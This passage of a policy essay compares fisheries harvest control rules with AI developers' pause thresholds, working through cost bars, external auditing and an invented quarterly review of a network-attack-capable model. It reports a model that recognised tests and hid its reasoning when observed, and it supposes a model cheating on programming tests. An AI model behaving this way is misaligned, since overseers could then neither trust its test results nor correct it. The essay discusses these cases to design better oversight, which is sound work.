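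The hardest question is who sets H, because a company bears only part of the harm it might cause. Suppose a needless pause wastes $1 billion of the company's work and sends another $1 billion of business to its rivals. The harm would cost society $19 billion, of which the company would pay $6 billion. The lost business is not a cost to society, since the rivals gain it, so society's bar for pausing is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The company's bar is 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. If the estimated chance of harm is 10%, even an honest and careful company would continue when society would want it to pause.

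Shared limits would narrow this difference. If every developer paused together, the company would lose no business to rivals and its bar would fall to 1/(1 + 6), or 14%. Also making the company liable for the full $19 billion would lower its bar to society's 5%. Narrowing the difference is a better argument for common standards than fairness between companies, but it works only if all the important developers take part.

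Society's C is also open to dispute. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other large benefits. They favour preparing the means to slow down while keeping the cost low if the risks prove exaggerated. If a needless pause cost the public another $4 billion in delayed benefits, the bar in the example would rise from 5% to 21%. But anyone who counts human extinction as the harm can make H so large that no evidence could justify continuing.

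A legislature or public regulator should therefore consult companies, scientists and the public, then set the bar before anyone sees a particular model's results. ICCAT's governments did something similar when they chose how much risk of overfishing to accept. Altman and Brockman themselves call the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence "one that society must answer". People independent of the company should then estimate p. If the same people set the bar and estimated p, they could adjust either number to get the decision they wanted.

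The bar is a risk threshold, so Koessler and her colleagues' doubts apply to it. An estimate that p is 6% rather than 4% may be little more than a guess. A regulator could use the bar mainly to set a limit for each test, since the developer can measure test results, and return to p only when the tests conflict. The committee would then have to state what it believes, even if its estimate is rough.

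### Objections to the comparison

No one has used simulation to test an AI developer's rule the way fisheries scientists test a management procedure. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as an underused way to test AI rules before they take effect. Lifland's group has made a start by projecting that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they estimate only the delay, not how often a threshold would miss a dangerous model.

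Developers could test for such misses by training a harmless skill into a model, teaching the model to hide it, and asking testers who know nothing about the skill to find it. The developer would know the right answer, just as modellers know the true number of fish in an operating model. If the testers found the hidden skill in 45 of 50 models, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. This would give the developer a tested range for its measurements. It would only partly answer the objection, because it would not cover abilities that a model hides in ways nobody has thought of, or show how much harm an undetected ability would do.

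AI progresses too fast for a yearly check to be useful, but a developer can check more often or set the alarm at a lower level. Suppose a threshold lies at a time horizon of 40 hours, and time horizons double every four months. To avoid crossing the threshold between reviews, the developer has to act at the levels in this table.

| Time between reviews | Growth between reviews | Level at which to act |
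|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 times | 5 hours |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| One month | 1.2 times | 34 hours |

With monthly reviews, a developer could let its models come much closer to the threshold, but only if it could measure them precisely enough. Of the three levels, only the 5-hour level for yearly reviews is within the range METR can measure reliably, which goes up to 16 hours. A review should also take place whenever a developer finishes a much more capable model, even if none is scheduled. Amodei's waiting period would instead slow development to give reviewers time to work.

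Acting early does not help much if the only option is a full stop. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares rules that block only unsafe models to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Harvest control rules avoid this problem by reducing the catch gradually. Westover's criticism is a reason to copy that gradual reduction, which the current frameworks lack. For example, a developer could reduce the computing power it uses for AI research in steps as its models approach a threshold.

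A more serious difference is that a model may recognise a test and behave well to influence the result, whereas fish that avoid a net aren't trying to change next year's catch limit. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

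Good test results are weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested, and a committee can partly calculate how much weaker. If a model behaves well in 100 independent tests but recognises 50 of them, only the other 50 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour then rises from about 3% to 6%. If it recognises them all, its good behaviour in testing is almost no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The share of tests that a model recognises should therefore be a separate indicator, with a limit beyond which the developer may no longer count good behaviour as evidence of safety. Monitoring real use also helps, but it detects misbehaviour only after it has begun.

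The objection about permanent harm limits what the rule may allow. A management procedure can correct many mistakes at the next survey, but a developer cannot recover a model once thieves have copied it. Mixed evidence should therefore never be enough to justify a permanent step, such as publishing a model's files. For reversible steps, such as limited internal use, the developer can apply the C / (C + H) rule and reassess soon afterwards. An exception procedure should also let the developer tighten precautions immediately but require outside approval to loosen them. The tuna metarules have a weaker version of this asymmetry.

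### Who checks the developer

Developers also assess themselves, and the experts in the 2024 survey generally agreed that conflicts of interest can distort thresholds. Companies may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* criticises the companies' frameworks for lacking real external accountability. An exception procedure without outsiders could make this worse, because a company could use it to make a decision it had already made look legitimate.

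In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each company. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

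OpenAI's first agreements fall short of that promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that they are short pilots and that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety commitments. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months and may publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, which is a good model for other evaluators because readers can at least learn that something is missing. But an exception procedure depends on someone checking whether the company applied its rule, and these agreements don't give anyone that task.

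A law could assign that task. Under Amodei's plan, government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret judgements. Lifland supports the power to block but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Westover expects that companies under pressure to continue would obtain official approval for dangerous models, because nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that such a model is safe.

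Both criticisms are reasonable, and they apply to any system in which auditors must decide whether a model is safe. Under an exception procedure, auditors decide only whether the company ran the agreed tests and whether the results are inside the range in which those tests work. They can judge this more reliably, and if either condition fails, a cautious default takes effect without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous. Auditors could still give in to pressure, so the company should not be able to choose or dismiss them.

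### An invented quarterly review

Suppose a developer reviews every three months whether a model can attack well-protected computer networks without human help. It has agreed on five tests, each with a limit, and must pause the model if two or more results exceed their limits. Otherwise work continues. A public regulator has set the threshold for exceptions at 5%, and three outside experts form a panel. The latest test results conflict.

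| Indicator | Result | Limit | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws | 42% of flaws | 60% | Below |
| Time saved by human experts who use the model | 15% | 50% | Below |
| Suspicious actions during internal use | 2 per 10,000 tasks | 5 per 10,000 | Below |
| Breaking into a simulated network | 9 of 20 attempts, or 45% | 30% | Above |
| Long programming tasks | 14 honest successes, 12 cheats, 14 failures | 50% | Spoiled |

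**Range check.** The panel first checks whether chance could explain the model's nine successes in 20 attempts on the simulated network. If the true success rate were 30%, the model would still do at least this well about one time in nine. The testers therefore run another 80 attempts, and the model succeeds in 38. It has now succeeded in 47 of 100 attempts, and the chance of doing at least that well with a true rate of 30% is well under one in a thousand. Fisheries scientists can't check a result this way, because they can't repeat last spring's survey.

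The spoiled test is a different problem. If the panel counts cheating as failure, the model scores 35% and the rule allows work to continue. If it counts cheating as success, the model scores 65%, two indicators are above their limits and the rule requires a pause. In the developer's trials of the test, earlier models cheated in at most 10% of attempts, while this model cheated in 30%. The panel declares an exception because the rule's output depends on a result outside the range seen in those trials. This step carries over from fisheries only in part, because the developer has tried out its tests but has not simulated what would happen in the world if it followed the rule.

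**Severity.** The panel considers two explanations. Either the simulated network is a fair test, and the low scores elsewhere come from poor tools and instructions, or the simulated network is easier to attack than real ones. The members give the first explanation a weight of 40%. If it is right, they estimate a 15% chance of serious harm before the next review. If the second is right, the chance is 1%. Overall it is

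0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 1% = 6.6%,

which is above the bar. The conclusion would change only if the weight on the first explanation fell below about 29%. Weighing rival hypotheses carries over directly, but a fisheries committee can base the figures within each hypothesis on a fitted model of the stock. Here they are expert opinion, so the panel publishes the 29% as well, to show how far its members could be wrong about the weight before the decision changed.

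The panel has options other than a full pause. It counts the harm as 19 times as great a loss as a needless full pause.

| Response | Cost if needless | Share of harm prevented | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 0 | None | 1.25 |
| Cut the model off from the internet and postpone its release | 0.2 | 70% | 0.56 |
| Pause all work on the model | 1 | All | 0.93 |

The restrictions have the lowest expected loss, though a full pause would be better if the chance of harm were above about 12%. The panel recommends the restrictions for two weeks, while the testers rebuild the programming test so that the model can't cheat the same way. If they have no usable result by then, a full pause starts automatically. The tuna metarules' range of responses, from collecting better data to an immediate stop, works well for AI monitoring, but their timetable doesn't, because tuna scientists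 can often wait a year for more evidence.

The company's leadership may accept the restrictions or choose the full pause, but it may not continue as before without the regulator's approval. This division of labour comes from ICCAT's bluefin measure, and it would work for an AI company only if the panel is independent and the regulator can enforce its decision. These conditions matter because a company's leaders answer mainly to its owners, whereas a government that allows too much fishing has to answer to its voters.

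**Published reasons.** The developer publishes the rule's two possible outputs, all five results, the panel's weights, the 5% bar and the date the restrictions end. It gives details of a successful attack only to the regulator and the panel because publishing them could help criminals, whereas fisheries bodies can usually publish their data in full. The developer also keeps a copy of the model as it was on the day of the review, so that testers with better methods can examine it years later and find out whether the panel was right about its abilities. Fisheries scientists have no equivalent, since they can't go back and count the fish that were in the sea in 2012.
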